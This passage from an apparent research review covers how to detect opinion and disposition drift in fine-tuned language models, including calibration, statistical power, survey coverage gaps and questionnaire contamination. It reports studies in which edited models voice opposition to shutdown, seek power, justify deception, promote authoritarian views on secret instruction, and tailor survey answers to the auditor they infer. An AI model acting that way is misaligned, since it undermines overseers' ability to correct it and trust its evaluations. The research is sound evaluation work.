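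Kamal and colleagues tested each trained copy many times with different prompts and sampling settings, but usually trained only one copy of each model on each dataset. Their significance tests therefore show that a particular copy differs from the unedited model, but not that a second copy trained on the same data would differ in the same way. The exception was the scientific summaries, on which they trained three copies of each model, but they compared only how well these copies summarised. One Falcon copy scored 0.20 on a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries, while the other two scored 0.48 and 0.46.

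The training procedure itself can also affect results on tests that aren't political. Training on secure code alone accounted for more than half of GPT-4o's move to extreme moral ratings, and Hunter and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for side effects of trait edits. They trained three copies of each of their models on data built like their other training data but designed to show no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training caused trait shifts about half the size of a trait edit's typical side effect.

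They also predicted each edit's side effects from the average shift in each trait across the other fine-tuning edits, leaving out edits aimed at that trait. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual shifts, compared with 0.34 for predictions from the neutral copies. Much of what looks like a side effect of training for cooperation, for example, would probably have followed training for something else. A developer who makes many edits to one model can subtract the average shift of the other edits, which may be a better correction than a single neutral run.

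In Qwen3.5-9B, the common movement was towards the version of the model without chat training (a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits). Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to remove some of the character the model's developers gave it. If opinions behave the same way, this might help explain why training on balanced economics and training on food safety both moved models to the right, since human feedback appears to have given some chat models their liberal answers. This is a guess, because neither research team tested it.

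Neutral data can also carry traits of the model that wrote it. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved strongly towards those of the writer when the writer was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but for Nemotron-120B the match was no better than chance. The same model should therefore write the answers for both the edit and its control. The economics data meets this condition because Claude Opus 4 wrote all three versions.

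### Calibrating a battery

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats a battery of questions like a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice, checks the reading against known weights and works out the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan's questions are about behaviour rather than opinions, but the method would work equally well for an opinion survey.

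The main battery has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Each question comes in six wordings. A second battery of the same size covers whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. A third has 35 questions, each in a single wording, about whether it refuses harmful requests. Another language model classifies each free-text reply as aligned or not, and the score is the percentage of aligned replies.

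The null test compares two samples of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan ran it on 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in 10 cases, the intervals would have been too narrow and the battery prone to false alarms.

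Known doses of harmful data can be used to calibrate the survey. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on answers to 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Every copy had the same questions and the same amount of training, so only the harmful content varied. With step-by-step reasoning off, Qwen's self-interest score fell steadily as the dose rose; with reasoning on, much of the change did not show. Compared with a copy trained only on correct advice, the score with reasoning off was 5 points lower when a quarter of the answers were harmful, 15 points lower at half, 30 at three quarters and 43 when all of them were.

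The copy trained on correct medical advice is the control edit. This training alone reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points and Qwen's, with reasoning off, by 31. Comparing the copies trained on harmful advice with the unedited models instead would have led Kaplan to blame the harmful advice for these drops too.

When a comparison finds no significant change, Kaplan also states how large a change the comparison could have missed. This bound is whichever end of the 90 per cent confidence interval is further from zero. For Qwen trained on a set in which a quarter of the answers were harmful, the interval ran from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3, so the bound is 9.2 points. This result is not significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of 9 points, and a reader told only that it was "not significant" might think the model was safe.

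A developer could calibrate an opinion battery in the same way, by mixing balanced and right-leaning economics answers in known proportions. If a training set with a quarter of its answers slanted produced no detectable shift, the developer would know not to use the battery for edits that weak. The copies should also run on the same machine, because Kaplan's readings of the unedited Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as some of the shifts a developer might want to detect.

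### How many items are enough?

The standard error of an average is the typical size of its chance error. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured shift is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the measured shift to pass that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold.

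For a battery of opinion items, the standard error of the average signed shift is the standard deviation of the item shifts divided by the square root of the number of items. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25, on a scale where moving from one end of the options to the other counts as 1. A developer should replace this assumed figure with one from their own data. With n items, the smallest average shift the battery can detect with 80 per cent power is then 2.8 × 0.25 / √n.

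| Battery | Items | Standard error | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,506 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Political Compass Test | 62 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 30 | 0.046 | 0.128 |
| One moral foundation | 6 | 0.102 | 0.286 |

A shift of 0.018 is equivalent to moving the answer to one item in 55 from one end of its scale to the other. Before the edit can be blamed, answers on the Political Compass Test have to shift by an average of about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring options. On the moral questionnaire, the average rating has to shift by 0.64 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The average for a single moral foundation has to shift by 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between the foundations that moderate Americans rate highest and lowest. Halving any of these thresholds takes four times as many items.

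The calculation assumes that the items are independent, meaning that an unusually large shift on one doesn't help predict the shifts on others. Survey items rarely meet this assumption. If an edit moves a model's answer on background checks for gun buyers, it will probably move its answer on assault weapons too, so the second item adds less information than the first. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between rewordings of a question multiplied the variance by up to three. If the variance also tripled in OpinionQA, the smallest detectable shift would rise from 0.018 to 0.031.

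Even a weak correlation between items' shifts matters when the groups are large. A standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in a group and r is the correlation between their shifts. OpinionQA's 15 polls have about 100 items each. With a correlation of 0.05 within each poll, the variance is about six times as large, so the 1,506 items are equivalent to roughly 250 independent ones, and the smallest detectable shift is 0.044. To allow for this, Kaplan calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole questions with all their rewordings. For OpinionQA, a developer could resample whole topics.

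More survey items can't make up for having only one training run. When Kaplan trained Llama twice on entirely harmful advice, changing only the random starting point, the self-interest score fell by 31 points in one copy and 25 in the other. These results agree within their margins of error, but a more precise battery might well have found a real difference between the copies. A developer checking the copy they plan to release needs only a precise measurement of that copy, but a researcher who says that country music moves models to the right needs several copies, because the claim is about the data.

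### Testing many topics at once

Testing each of OpinionQA's 15 polls separately can reveal a large shift on one topic that an average over the whole battery might hide. But each test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the polls are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent.

A simple correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so each poll must meet a threshold of 0.33 per cent. The overall chance of a false alarm then stays at or below 5 per cent, even if the polls are related. But the tests become less sensitive, and the smallest detectable shift rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 3.8, or from 0.070 to 0.094 for a poll of 100 independent items.

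Graham and colleagues tested nine economics-trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 19 categories of free-text questions and found significant shifts in 121 of the 171 combinations. Chance alone would produce about nine, so it can't explain the overall pattern, but it could easily explain an isolated result. For example, the copy trained on balanced answers to business questions shifted significantly in one of the ten main categories, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent tests is 40 per cent.

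Another solution is to search for drift with one set of questions and confirm it with another. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in Qwen after entirely harmful training. The overall score barely moved, but the score for self-interest got worse by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16. Kaplan then wrote new questions on these two subjects. On the new questions, the self-interest score was still clearly worse, by 12 points, but the oversight score was worse by less than 3, and the difference was no longer reliable. A developer using OpinionQA could do the same without writing new questions, by looking for drift in half of each topic's items and testing any drift found on the other half.

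## Which opinions do the batteries leave out?

A survey battery can check an edited model for changed opinions only on the subjects it covers. If a model's answers to all 1,506 OpinionQA questions stay the same after an edit, the developer has some evidence that its views on subjects such as guns and online privacy haven't changed. The test doesn't cover the model's views on being shut down, because pollsters have had no reason to ask people about that.

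A battery can also cover a subject and still miss a change in the model's views on it. Graham and colleagues broke down their OpinionQA results by poll. The figures below are closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans for copies of GPT-4.1 trained on academic economics answers or on musical taste. The breakdown leaves out the unedited model, so it shows how far apart the left- and right-trained copies ended up, but not how far either one moved.

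| Poll | Left economics | Right economics | Left music | Right music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns (labelled 2020) | +0.21 | −0.03 | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Economic inequality | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Sexual harassment | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| Family and relationships | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.11 | −0.14 |
| Race in America | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Trust in science | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

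The left-trained copies lean most clearly towards Democrats on guns, economic inequality and sexual harassment. However, the list of polls that Santurkar and colleagues published has only one on guns, from 2017, so the first row may show a different poll, perhaps the one on political views from July 2021. On the poll labelled as guns in 2017, the gap between the two economics copies is 0.11, less than half the gap in the first row.

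Every copy in the breakdown scored between −0.01 and +0.02 on race, including two trained on chatty economics answers. A developer who saw only these scores would probably conclude that the training had not changed the model's views on race.

The free-text answers suggest the opposite. When the researchers asked about the work of Charles Murray, an American political scientist known for his writing on race and intelligence, the unedited model was dismissive of it, but the copy trained on chatty right-leaning economics claimed that genes explain 70 to 80 per cent of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. When asked what it thought about Asian people, the copy trained on the academic answers described behavioural differences between groups as substantially heritable.

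These are selected examples, some from leading questions. To measure the problem more broadly, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts on far-right themes such as race science and antisemitism, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The unedited model averaged 0.09, and the copy trained on academic right-leaning economics averaged 0.28. The copy trained on balanced academic economics also averaged 0.28, so the slant of the academic answers can't explain that score. Slant seems to have mattered more in the other two styles. With chatty answers, the right-leaning copy scored 0.29 and the balanced copy 0.22. With practical business advice, the scores were 0.39 and 0.22. The copy trained on right-coded music scored 0.65, and its OpinionQA score on race was −0.01.

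### Why a poll can miss an extreme view

Because Pew often takes its answer options from what people say in open-ended trials, a view that few people volunteer is unlikely to become an option. One OpinionQA item asks whether shops and restaurants treat Black people less fairly than white people, white people less fairly than Black people, or both about equally. Someone who blames racial inequality on genes might well choose "about equally", but so would many people who don't. An edit could therefore make a model start blaming racial inequality on genes without changing its answer to this item.

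The party score can also miss large changes in a model's answers. The score is the model's closeness to Democrats minus its closeness to Republicans, so by the triangle inequality it can't exceed the average distance between the two parties' answers. If Democrats and Republicans differ by only 0.03 on a poll, no edit can push the score past 0.03, however far the answers move. This may be why the scores on trust in science are so small. It may also contribute to the result on race, if many of that poll's 114 questions don't divide the parties much. The direct distance between the edited and unedited models' answers would show how far the answers moved, but Graham and colleagues don't report it by poll.

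A model's average views on ordinary subjects can also shift only slightly while its replies on extreme views change a lot. The copy trained on material from right-leaning think tanks moved 0.07 to the right on average across ten subjects, while its left-leaning counterpart moved 0.11 to the left, so a poll of mainstream opinion would have made the left-leaning copy look like the bigger concern. Yet about 25 per cent of the right-leaning copy's replies to the extreme-views prompts scored 0.7 or higher, compared with 5 per cent for the left-leaning copy and 0.4 per cent for the unedited model.

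The batteries cover even mainstream politics unevenly. OpinionQA has 73 questions about guns and four about the justice system. On the assumptions used earlier for other batteries, four questions can reliably detect only a shift of at least 0.35, about a third of the length of the scale. OpinionQA is therefore a poor test of whether making a model more agreeable also makes it favour lighter criminal sentences.

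### American questions, asked in English

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as English-language and centred on the United States, and call for global equivalents. Its 104 questions on global attitudes are written from an American point of view; one asks whether the US should limit the number of Chinese students. An edit that changed a model's views on caste in India or on membership of the European Union would hardly show in its answers.

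Views on foreign politics can drift. In the free-text tests, academic right-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1's answers on non-Western politics 0.23 to the right, slightly more than its average shift over the ten subjects, and left-leaning economics moved them 0.20 to the left.

GlobalOpinionQA is a partial remedy. Researchers at Anthropic compiled it in 2023 from Pew's surveys in other countries and from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project that asks people in dozens of countries the same questions. Each question comes with answers by country, so a developer can see whether an edit moved a model towards, say, Turkish or Brazilian opinion. The World Values Survey also includes a few positions that American polls rarely offer, such as support for military rule. But questions written for dozens of countries leave out most local disputes, and asking them in English tests the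 model in only one language.

A test in one language can miss a very large change. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to three generations of OpenAI models, which scored as follows on the economic axis.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −5.65 | −5.68 | −5.71 |
| French | −0.87 | −6.62 | −7.43 |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the score changed by 0.03 points in English and 5.75 points in French. The French difference grew to about 7.6 points when the researchers replaced the official questionnaire with a new machine translation. These models are successive products, not edits of a single model, but a developer who compared two versions of an edited model only in English would also risk missing a change that appears in another language.

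Language also affected how the five models ranked against each other. When it changed from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings on each axis reversed, though some of these reversals involved models with nearly equal scores. Still, 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass.

The size of a particular language gap is less reliable. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but this gap vanished when Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded both questionnaires by translating them into German and back. On a second political test, scores still differed between languages, but often for different models. The researchers conclude that a score is specific to the combination of model, language and questionnaire.

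A constant gap between languages does not distort a before-and-after comparison, but it matters whether the edit has the same effect in each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite an experiment by Weeber and colleagues in which political training in English alone moved answers almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The German Wahl-O-Mat results for GPT-4.1 also show English training carrying over. These findings are reassuring for Western European languages but provide little evidence about Hindi or Arabic.

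### Questions that have aged

OpinionQA's newest poll dates from July 2021, so the battery has no questions about ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine or the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. An edit could change a model's views on all three without affecting its score.

Old wording is a smaller problem, since both versions of the model get the same questions, but some items depend on the date. A 2019 question asks whether the country's "current economic conditions" are helping or hurting white people. If the edit involves newer training data, the edited model may take "current" to mean a different year, and its answer may change even though its opinion has not. The human answers are also old, so a developer who uses them to decide which direction counts as rightward is relying on where the parties stood up to nine years ago.

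The Wahl-O-Mat avoids much of this because its publisher writes new statements for each election. But Graham and colleagues used the 2021 edition, which earlier researchers had given to ChatGPT. A newer edition would have covered more current issues, but its results would have been harder to compare with earlier work.

### Views that two axes cannot register

An edit can seriously alter a model without changing either of its Political Compass scores. Graham and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about food safety. One copy's training answers were accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine. They then tested the copies with 40 prompts in which users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. A judge model scored how firmly each reply pushed back, from 0 to 1. The unedited model scored 0.74 and the wellness copy 0.58, although the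 two were almost equally accurate in mathematics.

A third version, trained on false pseudoscientific answers, scored only 0.10. It also accepted fringe political claims from both sides, scoring 0.63 on the far-right prompts and 0.60 on a matching set of far-left ones. These two results would largely cancel on a left-right axis. When the researchers trained Gemma-3 12B on the same two datasets, neither detectably changed its average political lean. Some of the harm in the pseudoscience version of GPT-4.1 may be general damage, since its mathematics score fell by 16 points, but that can't explain the harm in the wellness version.

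Authoritarian sympathies are a less obvious gap, because one axis of the Political Compass runs from libertarian to authoritarian. But that axis combines attitudes to authority, personal freedom and social norms into one score, so a model could become more deferential to rulers and more relaxed about sex without its score changing. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) separates three parts of authoritarianism: support for harming people when the authorities approve (aggression), willingness to obey authority (submission), and attachment to traditional norms (conventionalism).

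AuAu combines 15 published questionnaires, 120 short scenarios in which the model chooses how to act, and 1,000 realistic writing requests, such as one for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. The researchers tested 17 models in English. When the models replied to the questionnaire statements in free text, the estimated share of authoritarian answers ranged from 15 per cent for YandexGPT 5 to 79 per cent for GigaChat, both Russian models. In the realistic writing tasks, the share never exceeded 8 per cent. Submission was the most common of the three parts of authoritarianism in those tasks, while conventionalism was widespread in the tests overall.

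Einwiller and colleagues also compared 17 models before and after adding a system prompt that told them to secretly promote authoritarian views. With the prompt, all but Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 agreed more with authoritarian statements in free text. The instrument therefore responds to a strong edit aimed at authoritarianism, but this test doesn't show whether training on economics or country music would shift the same views as a side effect.

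Their closest evidence on side effects comes from Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Chat training made the model's multiple-choice answers more authoritarian but its writing in realistic tasks less so. Across the finished models, multiple-choice scores were almost uncorrelated with authoritarian content in the realistic tasks (0.01). Free-text answers to the same statements had a correlation of 0.65 with that content, although with so few models the true figure could be between 0.02 and 0.91. A developer who wants to cover authoritarianism should therefore probably collect free-text answers instead of adding another multiple-choice questionnaire.

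A model's attitude to its own shutdown has no counterpart in surveys of people, so developers have no ready-made questions or human answers to compare with. Yet edits can affect it. Hunter and colleagues found that training models to claim sentience also strengthened self-preservation. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), whose figures Graham and colleagues reproduce, a copy of GPT-4.1 trained to say it was conscious expressed a negative view of being shut down in 25 per cent of trials and a desire for more power in 51 per cent. When Graham and colleagues instead put ten of the training examples in the unedited model's prompt, the figures were 12 and 87 per cent. Developers who want to track such attitudes have to write their own questions, as Kaplan did.

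### Searching without a fixed list

Adding subjects one at a time catches only changes that somebody thought to test for. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their free-text tests, whose categories they chose by hand. Another approach is to collect replies from the original and edited models and use a third model to look for differences.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do this in three stages. They first give both versions the same prompts, grouped by subject, and collect free-text replies. For each group, GPT-5 then reads about 20 replies from each version and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. A cheaper model tests the hypothesis on replies to prompts that GPT-5 was not shown. It reads one reply at a time, without being told which version wrote it, and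 scores how well the reply fits the description of each version. The hypothesis counts as confirmed if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of hypotheses. In the last stage, GPT-5 summarises the recurring themes.

The researchers tested the method by telling a model to adopt one of 36 known personas, then searching for the difference with prompts about other subjects. The search identified the right persona at least once in every run, and about 65 per cent of the prompt groups led to it.

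They then applied it to Llama 3 8B after ten small factual edits with ROME, the weight-editing method used in *CounterMoral*. A fixed battery of yes-or-no statements about personality and values, scored by the probability of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change, but the search found several. The edited model often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures from those places. The cause is fairly clear, because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model also tended to answer as if filling in an assessment form, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A developer would be unlikely to think of writing a question about Albania. The fixed battery did cover values, but its scoring probably missed the change in them, since a single "Yes" or "No" leaves out how the model explains its answer.

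Many of the hypotheses that the search produces fail the test. With the personality and value prompts, an average of only 41 of the 135 hypotheses about the ROME edits passed, with a standard deviation of 12 between runs. Some of the other 94 may describe real differences that were too weak to confirm. The correction aims to keep false discoveries to 5 per cent of the confirmed hypotheses, or about two in 41. Writing and testing each hypothesis costs roughly $0.09, or about $0.30 for each one confirmed, so the time people spend reading them is likely to matter more than the money. A confirmed hypothesis often combines several claims, and passing the test doesn't prove each of them.

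The search only partly solves the coverage problem, because someone still has to choose the prompts. When Pope and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from the personality and value prompts passed. About 10 of 50 passed with prompts that asked the model to finish sentences from Wikipedia, mostly because the edited model gave vaguer or less accurate completions. Without prompts about race, the search would not have found the claims about race and IQ. It can also miss rare replies, because it looks at typical ones.

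### What a fixed list is good for

Pope and colleagues present their method as a complement to fixed tests, and there are good reasons to keep both. First, a developer who gives the same questions to every edited model can tell whether this month's edit moved opinions further than last month's. That comparison is harder with a search, which may produce a differently worded description of each edit and whose scores depend on the wording of the hypothesis and on the model that tests it.

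A fixed list also lets researchers state a hypothesis before they see any answers. Terry did this before training models on sports teams, so the failed prediction counts as evidence. If Terry had searched for any difference between the two models, one would probably have turned up, and it would have been tempting to attribute it to the culture of the American South.

Testing one hypothesis stated in advance also takes less data than testing many. Suppose a real difference lets the testing model put a reply from each version in the right order 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Pope and colleagues calculate that confirming this difference with 80 per cent power takes about 144 judgements if it is the only hypothesis, and about 412 at a threshold strict enough for 135 hypotheses. The correction they actually use is usually less strict.

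The two methods work best in sequence. After an unfamiliar kind of edit, a developer can search for differences, write new questions about any that appear, and test those questions on a fresh copy of the model. Keeping the new questions in a separate module leaves the old ones unchanged, so their scores remain comparable. The 85 far-right prompts could serve as one such module. Someone had to suspect the problem before writing them, but Graham and colleagues have published their evaluation prompts, so other developers can run the same check after every edit.

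## Does it matter that models have seen the questionnaires before?

Most survey batteries have been on the internet for years, along with their scoring rules and many papers about their results, so a model's training data probably includes some of the items. This prior exposure, or contamination, may enable the model to recall the items, describe how researchers score them, produce whatever score someone requests, or detect that it is being tested. A model could do all four and still answer exactly as it would if the questions were new, so evidence of contamination does not by itself show that the answers are distorted.

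### What models know about psychological questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They tested 21 models on four questionnaires: the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (which covers values such as security and achievement) and the Short Dark Triad (which covers narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness).

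To test recall, they gave a model a questionnaire's name and an item number, asked for the item's text, and scored how closely the reply matched the real item's meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. They also hid the most informative word in each item and asked the model to supply it. To test knowledge of scoring, they asked which trait an item measures and how many points each answer earns. Finally, they named a score and asked for the answer that would produce it.

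On average, the models matched items to traits with an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits would score about 0.2. They supplied the hidden word 39 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. When asked for a particular score, they missed it by an average of 0.45 points, whereas random answers would miss by 1.73 points on a five-point scale and 2.17 on a six-point one.

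| Questionnaire | Similarity of recalled items | Similarity of a generic description | Hidden word supplied | Error in points per answer | Error in requested score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 0.36 | 0.32 | 34% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Portrait Values | 0.37 | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Moral Foundations | 0.17 | 0.30 | 35% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Short Dark Triad | 0.24 | 0.19 | 31% | 0.37 | 0.41 |

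Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, especially for the Big Five and Portrait Values questionnaires, but several of their results are weak evidence that the models had seen the questionnaires. An able reader who has never seen the moral questionnaire can tell that an item about suffering belongs under care rather than authority. The same reader can produce a requested score, because the researchers supplied the item, the trait and the answer options along with the target. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for both tasks. A better baseline would be the models' performance on newly written items about the same traits, but the researchers didn't measure this.

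They did provide a useful baseline for recall by comparing each real item with a short definition of the trait it measures. Similarity to the real items averaged 0.32 for the definitions and 0.31 for the models' attempts at recall. A typical model therefore did no better than if it had ignored the item number and described the trait.

But the average hides some real recall. Almost all of GPT-5's attempts at Big Five items were close matches, with a judge model rating them 5.7 out of 6 for similarity. GPT-5 also supplied 84 per cent of the hidden words in that questionnaire, which seems hard to do by guessing, because many items are just a short description of a person with the key adjective missing. Refusals make some other models difficult to assess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to recite 97 per cent of the moral items, but the few it produced were nearly word for word. A model may also have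 stored an item without its number, so the recall task probably understates what the models have memorised.

The moral questionnaire seems less affected than the other two well-known ones, though models filled in its hidden words at least as well as those of the Big Five. Its larger scoring error may come partly from the test instructions, which said that all scores were positive integers, although the questionnaire's official scale starts at 0. In most model families, the larger models showed more knowledge of the questionnaires, so today's models may well show more than the 21 tested.

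### Polls and the Political Compass

Han and colleagues didn't test opinion polls or the Political Compass. The best evidence on polls concerns a related kind of memory, remembering how people answered. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to estimate what share of a population had chosen each answer to a survey question. They expressed accuracy as a number of respondents. A model scores 50 if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as the results from 50 randomly chosen people.

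The researchers used older surveys, whose results the models could have seen, and 250 questions from polls that began after every model's training had ended. The table shows results for four of the strongest models. The comparison included only 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Model | General Social Survey | OpinionQA | New US polls |
|---|---|---|---|
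| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 79 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 38 | 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 30 | 42 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has very probably memorised some General Social Survey results. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a sample of 345 is typically off by less than 3 percentage points. The model also did better on OpinionQA than on the new polls, but by a much smaller margin, equivalent to an error of about 5.5 points instead of 6.7, and the old questions may be easier. The two GPT models did worse on OpinionQA than on the new polls. Most models therefore show no sign of having memorised OpinionQA's results.

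A model can also know how Americans answered without giving those answers as its own. That knowledge could still distort a score that measures how close the model's answers are to a human group's. If an edit made the model more inclined to report what the public thinks when asked for a view, its answers would move closer to the public's even if nothing else about it had changed.

There seems to be no comparable test of recall for the Political Compass. Its publisher has not released the scoring weights, so models can't have learned them from that source. But Debevc and colleagues were not the first to reconstruct the scoring of a political questionnaire, and such reconstructions may end up in training data. A model also hardly needs the weights to see which way a statement leans. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, sorted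 the 62 statements by reading them and found that 36 lean right, 20 lean left and 6 have no political direction.

### When prior exposure cancels out

If familiarity with a questionnaire adds half a point to a model's fairness score both before and after an edit, the half point cancels out in the difference between the two scores, just as the effect of a slanted phrasing does. Kaplan makes the same argument about judge models, whose errors cancel if they are the same in both measurements.

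Familiarity may not add a fixed amount to a model's score, though. The model's answer might instead blend a profile learned from published results with the answer it would give to an unfamiliar question. Suppose the learned profile gives an item a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model would score 0.4 if the question were unfamiliar, and it weights the two equally. Its measured score is then 0.55.

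If an edit moves the model's answer to an unfamiliar question from 0.4 to 0.6 but doesn't change how much the model relies on a learned profile, the measured score rises from 0.55 to 0.65, a shift of 0.1 when the real one is 0.2. Constant reliance on the profile therefore makes real drift look smaller but doesn't create false drift.

If the edit instead reduces the weight on the learned profile from 50 to 20 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured score falls by 0.09, to 0.46. Yet the model would answer a new question on the same subject exactly as before.

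The second case could explain some of the moral results after harmful training. Before Costa and Vicente trained it on insecure code, GPT-4.1 favoured care and fairness, as American liberals do in many published studies. Afterwards, it rated all five moral foundations highly. The training may have changed how the model judges or uses the scale, or it may have stopped the model from reproducing a familiar pattern. Newly written moral items would help separate these explanations. If the unedited model also favoured care and fairness on items it could not have seen, recall of the questionnaire probably did not produce the original pattern.

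Contamination cannot fully explain the drift after training on economics and music. The left- and right-trained copies also moved apart in the expected directions on new questions that Graham and colleagues wrote, whose answers the unedited models could not have learned. The sizes of the shifts are harder to compare because the questionnaires and the new questions use different measures.

### Survey questions in the edit's own training data

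Comparing a model before and after an edit doesn't cancel out contamination when the editing data contains the survey, because only the edited model has been trained on it. This can happen by accident, if a developer's training data includes text from a survey website, but some researchers fine-tune models on surveys deliberately.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict how different groups of Americans would respond to polls. They used 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, the source of OpinionQA, and left out every poll that OpinionQA uses. Each training example paired a group, such as people living in the South, with a question. Fine-tuning moved the model's probability for each listed answer towards the share of that group who had chosen it.

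The researchers then tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions with 22 groups. For Llama-2-7B, the average distance between the model's answers and a group's fell from 0.173 with the best simple prompt to 0.106 after training. For Llama-3-70B, it fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Two samples of the same people would differ by about 0.031. The training also helped on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

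OpinionQA is therefore not a neutral test of such an edit, even if its own polls are removed from the training data. The model has learned how Pew asks questions and how Americans tend to answer them. Its OpinionQA answers would very likely change, at least when the prompt names a group, but the change would be weak evidence that the model now treats these subjects differently in conversation. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey, which causes the same problem for GlobalOpinionQA.

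In their strictest test, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues left a whole area of politics out of the training. This rules out memorised answers to the tested questions, though the training and test items still came from the same family of polls. A developer can reduce the risk further by searching the training data for survey items, including reworded ones, and by adding a test with a different format and origin. Checking the names of the polls isn't enough, because pollsters often reuse questions.

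### Recognising a test

A model can recognise a test without having memorised any of it. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to models that are now several generations old. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify it as a personality survey from five items more than 90 per cent of the time.

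GPT-4's answers became more socially desirable as the number of personality items in each prompt increased. Increasing the number from one to 20 moved its scores towards the desirable end of each trait by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Telling the model that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five items. This is a good reason to put each item in a separate conversation, and to use the same number of items per prompt before and after an edit.

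Models can often tell that a question comes from a survey, even when each question is asked in a separate conversation. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass statements, 25 items from a Pew quiz and 1,540 from Pew's polls. When they asked the models to describe the person behind the questions, 94 per cent of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. For the 30 most partisan poll items, they asked which answer that person wanted to hear. The models picked the answer most favoured by Democrats 75 per cent of the time and the one most favoured by Republicans 11 per cent.

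The asker's stated politics had a large effect on the models' own answers. When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of 500 partisan items. This fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The researchers infer that the models already tailor their ordinary survey answers to an asker they expect to be left-leaning. They acknowledge that the introduction may also have worked partly as an instruction to sound conservative.

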